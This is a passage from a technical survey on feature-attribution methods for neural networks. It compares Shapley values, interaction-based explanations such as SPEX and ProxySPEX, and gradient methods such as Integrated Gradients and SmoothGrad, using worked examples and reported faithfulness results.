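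To show why consistency matters, the researchers imagine a system that recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive tests, A, B and C. Its explanation gives A and B a weight of 1 each and C a weight of 2. A doctor asks what the system would recommend without C, expecting 2 units. It recommends 3, and its new explanation gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each.

Shapley values behave this way in the running example. On the full input, they sum to the output, 3. If we mask x3, the remaining scores sum to 2, but the output is 1. If we recompute the Shapley values for this masked input, x1 still gets 1, but the score of x2 falls from 1 to 0.

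The best additive fit is consistent, because −0.5 + x1 + x2 + x3 is the same function for all eight masks. But it predicts 2.5 for the full input, where the output is 3. Not requiring an exact match on the full and fully masked inputs halves the total squared error. Adding a term for the pair makes the explanation both exact and consistent, but only because the class of simple functions then contains f itself.

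The Fourier form from section 2 separates the avoidable part of the error from the unavoidable part. The mean squared error of x1 + x2 + x3 is 0.5. Half of this is avoidable and arises because the average output is 1.5 when it should be 1. Zhang and colleagues call the avoidable part the truthful gap, which is 0.25 for the Shapley values and 0 for the best additive fit. The other 0.25 comes from the missing pair coefficient of ½, and no additive explanation can remove it.

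The conflict can be much more severe than this. Suppose that

f = x1 + x2 + … + x10 + 3·x1·x2·…·x10,

which adds 3 to an additive function if all ten features are present. Its output on the full input is 13. The best additive fit has a random-mask R² of 0.997 but predicts 10.03 for the full input, because only one mask in 1,024 reveals the last term. The Shapley values are 1.3 for each feature. They sum to exactly 13, but their R² is 0.03, because they spread the extra 3 over masks on which it never appears. Someone who wants to know why the output was 13 needs to hear about the last term, and a surrogate with a nearly perfect R² does not mention it.

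Zhang and colleagues also measured truthful gaps on real networks, counting all groups of up to three features. Their own method, Harmonica, is a LASSO over the Fourier terms of small groups, fitted to random masks. For film reviews with sentences as features, the gap was 0.17 for the version of Harmonica that includes groups of three, 1.39 for SHAP and 15.53 for Faith-Shap with pairs. For photographs, the gaps were 0.25, 2.02 and 0.43. Harmonica was likely to do well, because it fits the same quantity that the test measures. More surprisingly, Faith-Shap's result on film reviews shows that an explanation with pairs can be much less accurate than an additive one.

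The researchers then relaxed consistency by fitting several surrogates, each to a different region of the masks. This lowered the error further, but the explanation changes from one region to the next.

### SPEX: finding groups without listing them

SPEX, a method from Kang and colleagues, avoids listing every group by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and designing the masks so that the outputs reveal which ones.

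1. **Coded masks.** SPEX draws eight random subsets of the features and combines them in every possible way. A feature flips between kept and masked each time a chosen subset contains it. This produces 256 masks, and SPEX runs the network on each.

2. **A small Fourier transform.** Transforming the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers. Each is the sum of the Fourier coefficients of a very large number of groups, almost all of them close to 0. Two groups end up in the same sum if, for each of the eight subsets, both overlap it in an even number of features or both in an odd number. If there are 100 large coefficients, about two thirds of them will be the only large one in their sum.

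3. **Decoding.** SPEX then has to find out which group a large coefficient belongs to. It runs the 256 masks again with a fixed set of features flipped in every mask. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the flipped features, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Repeating this with other sets produces a pattern of signs that identifies the group.

4. **Subtracting and repeating.** SPEX does all this with three independent draws of the eight subsets. Once it has identified a group from one draw, it subtracts the group's coefficient from the sums in all three. Some sums that had two large coefficients then have only one, which SPEX can decode in turn.

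To see how the decoding works, suppose there are seven features and the large coefficient belongs to only one of them. SPEX could flip features 1, 3, 5 and 7, then 2, 3, 6 and 7, then 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the sign stays the same the first time and reverses the other two times, the feature must be number 6, because only that feature is missing from the first set and present in the other two. Three extra runs are enough to tell seven features apart.

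For larger groups, SPEX takes the sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. With the settings in the paper, the basic decoder identifies a group if its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For example, it can recover a group of three features even if noise has reversed two of the signs.

A single explanation takes many network calls, but the number grows slowly with the length of the input, from about 21,500 for 12 to 36 features to about 43,000 for 1,000 to 2,000 features.

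### ProxySPEX: learning from a stand-in

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many calls to the network as SPEX. It runs the network on randomly masked inputs and predicts the outputs with boosted trees, a series of small decision trees each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients, keeps the largest, and optionally refits them to the network's original outputs.

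Computing the coefficients requires only averages and differences. At each split, let A be the result from the branch where the feature is masked and B the result from the branch where it is present. The combined result is (A + B)/2 plus (A − B)/2 times χ, the ±1 variable for that feature.

Take a tree for the second term of the running example, 2·x2·x3. It splits on x2 first. If x2 is masked, the tree returns 0. If x2 is present, the tree splits on x3 and returns 0 or 2. The split on x3 gives 1 − χ3. Combining this with the 0 from the other branch of x2 gives

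½ − ½χ2 − ½χ3 + ½χ23.

A tree for x1 gives ½ − ½χ1, and the sum of the two is the Fourier form of f from section 2.

Trees suit this task if the important interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a group with a large coefficient contains smaller groups that also have large coefficients. A tree is built one split at a time, taking whichever split reduces the error most. In the running example, splitting on x2 reduces the error even before any split on x3. In the XOR of two features, splitting on either feature alone does not reduce the error, so this rule gives no reason to make the first split.

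To check whether language models have hierarchical interactions, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on film reviews and on images with captions until R² was above 0.9. For each group of features with one of the largest coefficients, they calculated what share of the groups formed by dropping one feature also had one of the largest coefficients. The average share was consistently above 80%.

This measure favours lists with many single features, because a single feature counts as fully hierarchical whenever the constant is on the list. A list with the constant, 90 single features and 9 groups with none of their subsets present would score 91%. A stricter measure, which requires every subset of a group to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew but remained high. Boosted trees also predicted the outputs much better than random forests and small neural networks did on the same reviews, which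 is further evidence of hierarchy.

### How much do groups add?

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with other methods by their R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. They used DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, for the film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B, from 2024, for the questions. The third column gives the results of Faith-Banzhaf with pairs, where the researchers could compute it.

| Task and length of input | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | SPEX | SHAP |
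| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | | 0.82 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 256–511 words | 0.43 | | 0.48 | −5.29 |
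| Questions about several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| Questions about several articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The reported advantage of SPEX over additive methods is about 20%, but it ranges from 0.05 to 0.49 in the table. Where both results are available, pairs alone account for most of the gain, except on the shortest questions about articles. The high scores on the shortest inputs are less impressive than they look, because an input of 14 words has only 16,384 possible masks, about as many as the network calls SPEX makes for inputs of that length.

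The negative R² values for SHAP do not mean that the Shapley values are wrong. Suppose that a network outputs 1 if at least one of three features is present, and 0 otherwise. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, so the Shapley values predict an output of 1/3 when one feature is present and 2/3 when two are, but the actual output is 1 in both cases. Their random-mask R² is −0.90, compared with 0.43 for the best additive fit. Long reviews may behave similarly, since a positive review often still reads as positive with half of its words masked. Errors in estimating the Shapley values from a limited sample of masks probably also lower the R².

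ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive LASSO given the same number of network calls. The additive fit soon stopped improving, which suggests it had reached the limit for explanations without feature groups. SPEX matched the LASSO only at the largest budgets. ProxySPEX took about a third of SPEX's time on DistilBERT and a fifth on CLIP. Fitting its trees offsets part of the time saved by making fewer network calls.

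The two groups also ran a removal test, using each surrogate to choose the features whose removal should change the output most. Removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the LASSO. The test is useful because it starts from the original input, where a high R² on random masks guarantees little about the surrogate's accuracy.

### Are real networks nearly low-order?

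Ren and colleagues prove that a network has few large Möbius effects if it meets three conditions:

- No group larger than some size M has an effect.
- The average output rises, or at least does not fall, as more features are present.
- The average output does not fall too steeply as features disappear. With m′ of m features left, it must be at least (m′/m)^p times as large, for some constant p.

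They measure the output relative to the fully masked input. In the running example, the average output is 1/3 with one feature present, 4/3 with two and 3 with three. This average grows with the square of the number of features present, so the last condition holds with p = 2. For an additive function with a positive total, p = 1 is enough.

Under these conditions, the number of large effects of each order grows roughly as n^p for n features, apart from a correction to the exponent. Without these conditions, it would grow much faster. The bound weakens if positive and negative effects of the same order nearly cancel.

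The researchers checked the conditions on the three language models from section 2, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. The average output rose steadily for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible effects per sentence, about 30 to 50 on average were at least 5% as large as the strongest one. The theorem's bound was much looser, between 184 and 293. Sentences that broke the second condition also had few large effects, about 43 to 80 on average, so the condition does not seem necessary.

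The theorem is evidence that few effects are large, but it cannot show that the large ones belong to small groups, because its first condition assumes a limit on group size. In the experiment, that limit was nine out of ten words, which excluded only the group of all ten. The evidence that large groups matter little is that their measured effects were usually close to zero in these models, as section 2 described. The number of large effects still does not determine how accurate an explanation is, since many small effects can add up.

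Results for more recent models are similar. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, typically extracted 50 to 150 interactions per prompt from open models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. They allowed OR interactions as well as ANDs, which keeps the list short when any one of several words can have the same effect. Interactions that two models shared tended to involve fewer words and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. Those found in only one model involved more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out.

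Lou and colleagues suggest that the unshared interactions behave like noise. They may be noise for prediction, but a faithful explanation of one model has to include them, because effects that cancel on the full prompt may not cancel when some words are masked.

Without relying on masks, Ferrere and colleagues estimated the functional ANOVA of trained models on six tabular datasets with 8 to 81 features, then checked how well the low-order parts reproduced the models' predictions on real data. Main effects and pairs together gave an R² of at least 0.85 for every model. For the neural networks, main effects alone gave 0.88, 0.89 and 0.94 on three of the datasets, and main effects and pairs together gave 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 on the other three.

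This result is more convincing for ordinary use of the models because it comes from real inputs, whereas masked inputs can be unlike the training data. But each main effect here is a whole curve, which can be much more flexible than a single score per feature. Two of the four types of model are additive by design, some with pairwise terms, so their high scores mainly confirm that the method works. The researchers describe the experiments as a proof of concept, and the data are tables with a few dozen columns, which are very different from text or photographs.

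For language models, Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the R² of ProxySPEX's full set. The explanation therefore had fewer terms than the test reviews had words (256 to 512). But this shows only that 200 terms capture what the boosted trees learned, and the trees miss part of the network's behaviour.

Overall, the evidence suggests that many networks are close to low-order functions on average over random masks or real tabular data. It does not show this for each output, and a substantial part of the variance on long texts remains unexplained. It also does not rule out strong pairwise interactions in large contexts, which section 7 examines.

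### Where low-order explanations fail

Some functions have no short description of this kind. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that decides whether a binary sequence has an even or odd number of ones. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so the output depends on all the digits jointly.

They also describe a network that recognises the sky if any one of many patches is blue. This is a large OR, with a Möbius effect for every possible group of patches, all the same size. Treating the OR as a single interaction solves this problem, but the explanation has to allow for it in advance.

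ProxySPEX also needs hierarchy. Butler and colleagues tested it on an artificial function with ten Fourier terms, each for a random group of five features, and no terms for smaller groups to help the trees find them. The boosted trees fitted this function poorly, even though it was extremely sparse. SPEX does not need hierarchy, but it still requires that few coefficients be large.

Many of the most detailed results cover short inputs, because checking every mask is possible only for a few features. Ren and colleagues' experiment used ten words, which produce 1,024 masks, whereas 300 words would produce about 10^90. Treating sentences as features reduces the number of masks but hides any interactions between words within a sentence.

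The explanations can also be hard for people to read. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX used an average of 370 terms. The lists for long reviews were shorter but still had around 80 to 120 terms. The Fourier terms are also hard to interpret directly, because each depends on whether the number of masked features in a group is even or odd. Kang and colleagues convert them to other scores, such as Möbius effects, and show only the strongest.

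They tried this on a version of the trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from five people. The prompt adds that pulling the lever might strain you, as you haven't stretched, and asks whether it is true that you should not pull it. GPT-4o mini (2024) wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX also found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

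Llama 3.2 3B did about as badly, with an accuracy of 11.8%. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, although that sentence should only make the right answer easier to find. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports the explanation. But SPEX also reported a strong interaction among the words "you", "haven't" and "yet", which is hard to interpret.

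## Gradient saliency compared with low-order explanations

The explanations in section 5 come from running a network on many masked copies of an input, sometimes tens of thousands. A gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The extra computation for a low-order explanation is justified only if it describes the network better than a gradient does, and that depends on which changes to the input the scores should predict.

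### Four gradient methods

Write ∂f/∂x_i for the derivative of the output with respect to feature i, x for the input and b for the baseline. Gradient saliency is the derivative at the input:

∂f/∂x_i (x).

Its size depends on the feature's units. If a model predicts house prices and someone converts floor area from square metres to square feet, the derivative becomes about 11 times smaller, although the house and its predicted price stay the same. Gradient times input removes this dependence by multiplying the derivative by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is usually zero:

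(x_i − b_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x).

SmoothGrad averages the derivative over n noisy copies of the input, where each ε_k is a fresh draw of random noise:

(1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε_k), summed over k = 1 to n.

Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and then multiplies by the distance:

(x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

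Integrated Gradients is the only one of the four that is always efficient.

For text, the gradient has to be reduced to one score per word, because a word enters a language model as a long list of numbers and the gradient has a value for each number. Researchers either take the gradient's norm, which discards the sign, or multiply each gradient value by the matching input value and add up the results, which keeps the sign. This choice affects the comparisons a good deal.

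### Slight changes and complete removal

A derivative measures the effect of changing a feature slightly, and masking measures the effect of replacing it with a baseline value. The two agree if the output changes at a constant rate between the input and the baseline. Two functions of a single feature, both with a baseline of 0, show how they can disagree when the rate varies.

The saturated unit is f = min(x, 1), which a network can build from the ReLU function in section 4 as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. The rippled line is f = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), which looks straight from a distance but has tiny, steep waves.

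| Score | Saturated unit at x = 2 | Rippled line at x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 6.6 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 6.6 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of about 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1.0 |
| Drop in output when masked | 1 | 1.0 |

The unit is saturated at x = 2, so small changes in x don't affect its output and its gradient is 0, even though removing the feature would remove the whole output. SmoothGrad also gives 0 because a little noise leaves the unit saturated. Integrated Gradients correctly measures the drop in output from removing the feature because its path crosses the region where the unit still responds.

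On the rippled line, the gradient is 6.6 at x = 1 and −5.7 at x = 1.003, although the output is about 1 at both points. SmoothGrad works here because averaging the gradient over noisy inputs cancels the ripples.

Saturation is common in classifiers because a probability cannot rise above 1. Suppose a feature adds 6 to the raw score for a class, and the probability is 0.5 without it. With the feature present, the probability is 0.998 and its derivative with respect to the feature is only 0.015, but masking the feature would lower the probability by almost 0.5. Explaining the raw score instead avoids this problem because the derivative and the drop are both 6.

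Masking one feature can miss saturation too, as with the OR function in section 3. A continuous version of OR is min(x1 + x2, 1). At (1, 1), both of its derivatives are also 0, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each feature 0.5.

### The running example

The derivatives of f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 are 1, 2·x3 and 2·x2, so the gradient at the full input is (1, 2, 2). Masking x1, x2 or x3 alone lowers the output by 1, 2 or 2, respectively. The gradient matches these drops exactly because f is linear in each feature when the other two are fixed.

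To use the gradient on other masks, we can start from the full output of 3 and subtract the score of each masked feature. This gives −2 + x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3, one of the surrogates in section 5, which has a random-mask R² of 0 (0.25 with the best constant in place of −2). The fit is poor because the surrogate subtracts the joint contribution of x2 and x3 twice when both are masked.

Whether the gradient is less faithful than a surrogate depends on the test. The gradient is perfectly faithful on a test that masks one feature, but useless or nearly useless on a test that covers all masks.

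SmoothGrad also gives (1, 2, 2), since zero-mean noise leaves the average derivative unchanged. Along the path of Integrated Gradients, the derivatives are 1, 2α and 2α, which average to (1, 1, 1). These are the Shapley values, and with the best constant they give an R² of 0.75 on random masks, the highest possible for an additive explanation. However, Integrated Gradients is worse than plain saliency at predicting the effect of masking one feature.

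Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different scores. For x1·x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 each. The Shapley value depends only on the four masked outputs, which are the same as those of x1·x2. Integrated Gradients also depends on how the function behaves between the baseline and the input.

### Language models fine-tuned with masking

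Most comparisons on real networks rely on masking, which raises the problem of unfamiliar inputs from section 3. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) addresses this by including masked text in fine-tuning. The paper fine-tuned the 2019 language model RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. The resulting models did as well on intact text as models with ordinary fine-tuning. On fully masked text, the ordinary models did worse than always choosing the most common class, while the models trained with masking did not. A statistical test of the new models' internal activity also found no sign that masked texts were unfamiliar inputs, except on a few datasets when every word was masked.

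The researchers then compared nine ways of scoring words. For each method, they masked the highest-scoring share of the words, rescored the rest, and repeated this until no words were left. Rescoring matters when a text repeats itself, because a word can become important once its duplicate is masked. Each method's result is the area between the model's performance curves under this procedure and under random masking. A higher number is better, and a negative one means the method did worse than random masking.

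| Method | Film reviews (SST2) | Artificial reasoning questions (bAbI-2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency (length) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient times input, without sign | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, without sign | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Occlusion, without sign | 16.6 | 28.5 |
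| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

The researchers conclude that occlusion-based methods were consistently the most faithful. On the film reviews, signed occlusion is far ahead of every gradient method and close to the last row, which comes from searching for the order that does best on the test itself. On the reasoning questions, it ties with Integrated Gradients.

Much of the lead comes from the sign. Without signs, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and occlusion score 12.2, 13.7 and 16.6 on the film reviews, and they hardly differ on the reasoning questions. Signed scores make it possible to mask only the words that support the model's answer, which may push the model to the opposite answer and lower its performance further than masking everything would. The researchers say that comparing signed with unsigned scores may be unfair, and leave the judgement to the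 reader.

They also point out that occlusion could be expected to do well, because it runs the model on masked inputs and their fine-tuning had made such inputs familiar. They could not measure how much the fine-tuning helped, because their test would be invalid without it. The experiment is good evidence that masking one word at a time beats gradients for models like these. It did not test fitted surrogates or scores for groups of words.

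### Filtering the gradients of image classifiers

Gradient maps of photographs usually look grainy. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the grain to the way many image classifiers shrink their internal maps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, that value receives the block's whole gradient and the rest get 0, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The pattern appeared in both an untrained and a trained ResNet50. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which divides the gradient equally within the block, greatly reduced it.

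If the grain came from the network's design, removing it should barely affect how well the gradient predicts the effect of small changes to the image. The researchers separated each gradient into coarse and fine patterns and removed the fine ones. The filtered gradient predicted these effects nearly as well as the original.

They then chose how much detail to remove for each network and attribution method. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for ResNet50 on 1,280 photographs (higher is better), and the time the unfiltered method took for 100 photographs.

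| Method | Original | Filtered | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 8.25 |
| SquareGrad (averages squared gradients) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | | 368 |
| Sobol (masks many regions at once) | 0.34 | | 578 |
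| RISE | 0.41 | | 626 |

Filtering closed much of the gap between removal methods and both gradient saliency and SmoothGrad. RISE was still the best, but it took over 800 times as long as gradient saliency. Even without filtering, the gradient and removal methods overlapped in performance. Occlusion did barely better than gradient saliency, and SquareGrad beat every removal method except RISE. Filtering helped less on a vision transformer, which suggests that grainy gradients there have another cause.

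This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it appears from the table, for three reasons. Muzellec and colleagues chose the amount of filtering to maximise this same score, although on different photographs. On a second test, which compares the attribution scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of masking them, filtering lowered the result for gradient saliency from 0.40 to 0.39 and for SmoothGrad from 0.45 to 0.44. They attribute this to a bias in the second test, which gives better results even to random maps if they contain fine detail. Finally, guided backpropagation scored higher than Integrated Gradients and occlusion, even though it fails the random-weight test in section 4.

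### A test that Integrated Gradients won

In an appendix to *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared Integrated Gradients with KernelSHAP on a small network that recognised the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. They kept the highest-scoring pixels of each image, set the rest to zero and counted how often the network's answer stayed the same. They repeated the test on photographs of T-shirts, trousers and pullovers.

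| Images and pixels kept, out of 784 | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 200 | 99.10% | 67.33% |
| Digits, 300 | 99.52% | 67.33% |
| Digits, 400 | 99.52% | 67.33% |
| Clothing, 200 | 92.93% | 52.30% |
| Clothing, 300 | 94.43% | 59.63% |
| Clothing, 400 | 94.43% | 62.77% |

A gradient method beats a surrogate here by at least 30 points on a test that masks pixels. However, the test suits Integrated Gradients, because most of the pixels around a digit are black and get a score of exactly 0 with a black baseline. The highest-scoring pixels are therefore in the digit's strokes, and keeping them leaves the digit recognisable.

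Exact Shapley values would share this advantage, because masking a pixel that equals its baseline cannot change the output. KernelSHAP estimates these values from a sample of masks, and estimating 784 scores at once takes at least 784 different masks, and many more for a precise result. Its identical score for 200, 300 and 400 digit pixels also suggests that it chose the extra pixels almost arbitrarily. The result probably reflects the difficulty of sampling with too many features more than a difference in what the two methods are meant to measure, but anyone who uses KernelSHAP on single pixels will still run into it.

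The main experiments in the same paper gave the opposite result. Vo and colleagues kept only the ten highest-scoring words of each text and again counted how often the model's answer stayed the same. LIME beat Functional Information, which uses gradients at randomly sampled inputs, by 79.0% to 71.7% on film reviews, 80.6% to 66.3% on hate speech and 86.6% to 76.1% on news articles. Texts have far fewer features than images have pixels, so a surrogate needs fewer masks to estimate its scores.

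### Comparisons on recent language models

Researchers have tested many attribution methods on language models since 2025, but few of these tests compare gradients with removal methods on enough examples to be conclusive.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, come closest. They compared two gradient methods with LIME, occlusion and their own score on six small models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, using infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their score is also a removal method, but instead of using a fixed baseline, it averages over every token that could replace the removed one, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and then measures how much less probable the original response becomes. They report that their score did better than the other methods or came close in most cases, but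 they do not say whether the gradient methods or the older removal methods did better. The experiment used only seven prompts.

Comparisons of gradient methods disagree about Integrated Gradients. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that it performs poorly on language models because most of its path lies far from any real text. In one of the paper's examples, it gives too much weight to the beginning of a prompt and hides "Columbia", the word that determined the answer. But *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports much better combined faithfulness scores for it than for gradient times input on Llama 3.1 8B: 14.6 versus 8.7 on factual questions, 61.6 versus 29.2 on reading comprehension, and 11.1 versus 1.7 on film reviews. Results on three datasets are stronger evidence than one example. Both findings could still hold, since a method can beat gradient times input and still often mislead.

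The way a test removes words can also decide which method ranks higher. *ICE* (2026) compared gradients with attention weights on seven models in six languages and found that the ranking depended on the removal procedure in every language. Tests that mask words at random, using each word's score as its probability of staying, can also favor methods that give higher scores overall. Suppose one method gives every word in a ten-word sentence a score of 0.8 and another gives every word 0.2. Neither shows which words matter, but the first keeps eight words on average and the second keeps two, so the model's output will usually stay closer to the original under the first.

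*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects this by raising all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the paper compares raw attention weights, four gradient methods, a method that zeroes words inside the model, random scores, and a new method that combines gradients with attention. The new method did well when the test removed the important words, but no method was best throughout when the test kept them.

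### Does random-mask R² favour surrogates?

A surrogate's scores are fitted to predict the network's outputs on masked inputs, and random-mask R² measures how well an explanation predicts those outputs. The best least-squares fit has, by definition, the highest R² of any additive explanation, so a gradient can at most tie with it, whatever the network. Measuring R² on new masks does not remove this advantage, because they come from the same distribution as the masks used for the fit.

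Other methods besides surrogates also have tests that suit them. Sarpong and Commey note that one measure of faithfulness checks only whether the scores add up to the change in output, so every efficient method passes it trivially. Occlusion, by construction, perfectly predicts the effect of masking one feature. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that removal methods may score best on the usual benchmarks because they optimise much the same quantities that the benchmarks measure.

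A high random-mask R² is still useful if the reader wants to know what happens when about half of the input is removed. To find out whether surrogates are more faithful in general, we need tests that neither family is fitted to. The known-answer tests in section 4 meet this requirement, and neither family consistently does better on them. Gradients and occlusion were nearly perfect on disconnected photographs, where RISE did poorly. On trojans, occlusion was clearly the best, while gradient saliency and LIME were among several methods with modest results.

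In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues tested whether attributions predict the effect of moderate changes to one feature. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the attribution could show both which direction raised the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature.

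SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to random guessing. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

LIME is a surrogate method and Integrated Gradients is a gradient method, yet each did about as well as methods from the other family. In this experiment, LIME fitted its linear function to slightly noisy copies of the input, so it described the same small neighbourhood as a gradient. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both describe how the network's output changes between a baseline and the input. How far from the input a method evaluates the network seems to matter more than whether it uses derivatives.

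The evidence that group scores are more faithful than gradient saliency is indirect, because the experiments on SPEX and ProxySPEX compared them mainly with additive methods and not with gradients. The claim holds if group scores are more faithful than additive fits, which section 5 supports, and additive fits are more faithful than gradients, which is certain on random masks but unsettled elsewhere. Gradient methods such as Integrated Hessians can also score pairs, so the two approaches could be compared directly on networks with known groups.

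### Why efficient scores can miss local behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the failure of SHAP and Integrated Gradients follows from two properties, and that it extends to any method with both. The first is efficiency, which they call completeness. The second is linearity, meaning that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

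An example with one feature and a baseline of 0 shows why. The functions f = x and f = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input x = 1, so every efficient method has to give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the first function has a derivative of 1 and the second has a derivative of −1, so the score doesn't show whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

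The general proof works in the same way. Choose any two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling. Leave the function alone near the input and change it further away, until the difference between the output at the input and the average output at the baseline is whatever we like. Functions with opposite local behaviour can then have the same score. The theorem states that, for any rule that uses only the scores to decide between the two,

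specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects one behaviour in the worst case, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly recognises the other. A coin toss achieves equality. The proof requires that the baseline data include some values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of networks be flexible enough to contain the altered functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

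Gradient saliency does not have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if the derivative exists, it can always be used to distinguish a feature that matters from one that does not in a small enough neighbourhood. They also stress that gradients fail for larger changes, as with the saturated unit.

LIME and the Fourier fits are not efficient in general, so the theorem does not cover them, but masking gives them a similar limitation. Each feature in a masked input is either at its original value or at its baseline. If these values are 1 and 0, the functions x and 3x − 2x² agree at both, so any method fitted to masked outputs gives the two functions the same explanation. Even a random-mask R² of 1 would therefore not show how a slight change in a feature affects the output.

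The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may not produce such awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a result about averages. They take functions of the form a·x^n − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and show that for suitable baselines the sign of an efficient, linear score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. With n = 2 and baseline values with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, it is wrong 30% of the time. Their experiments address the concern better because they used trained networks, though most of these were small.

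Their alternative is to define the question precisely and query the network until the answer is clear. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a feature does, and we want to know whether a 5% change in the feature can change the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect such an effect in one feature at least 92% of the time. Ten features that may act together require roughly 20,000 queries, about as many as SPEX uses on a short text.

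### When an explanation carries information

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation adds to what we know about a network when we already know its output on the input being explained.

One definition of an informative explanation starts with all the functions the network might be computing, given what we know about it, and keeps those that give the observed output on the input being explained. The explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that would also have produced the same explanation lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels on random inputs. An explanation that rules out a few functions without lowering this complexity is not informative.

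For gradients, the results depend on how fast the function can change:

- If we know that the function is linear, the output and the gradient at one point identify it completely.
- If the function may have small, steep waves like those of the rippled line, the gradient is not informative. We could change the waves near the input to produce any gradient, without affecting the outputs we might see elsewhere.
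- If the function could be any differentiable function, the gradient is not informative for the same reason.
- If the gradient has a limited size and cannot change quickly from one point to the next, it is informative.

A limit on the gradient's size is enough if the explanation also comes with a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input, but it is not enough by itself.

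Low-order explanations have the same weakness. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative if the function could be a decision tree of any depth. It is informative for trees of limited depth, if the complexity is measured on enough points. SHAP values at one input depend on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep tree can match the given SHAP values by adjusting its outputs in tiny regions, so its outputs elsewhere can be anything.

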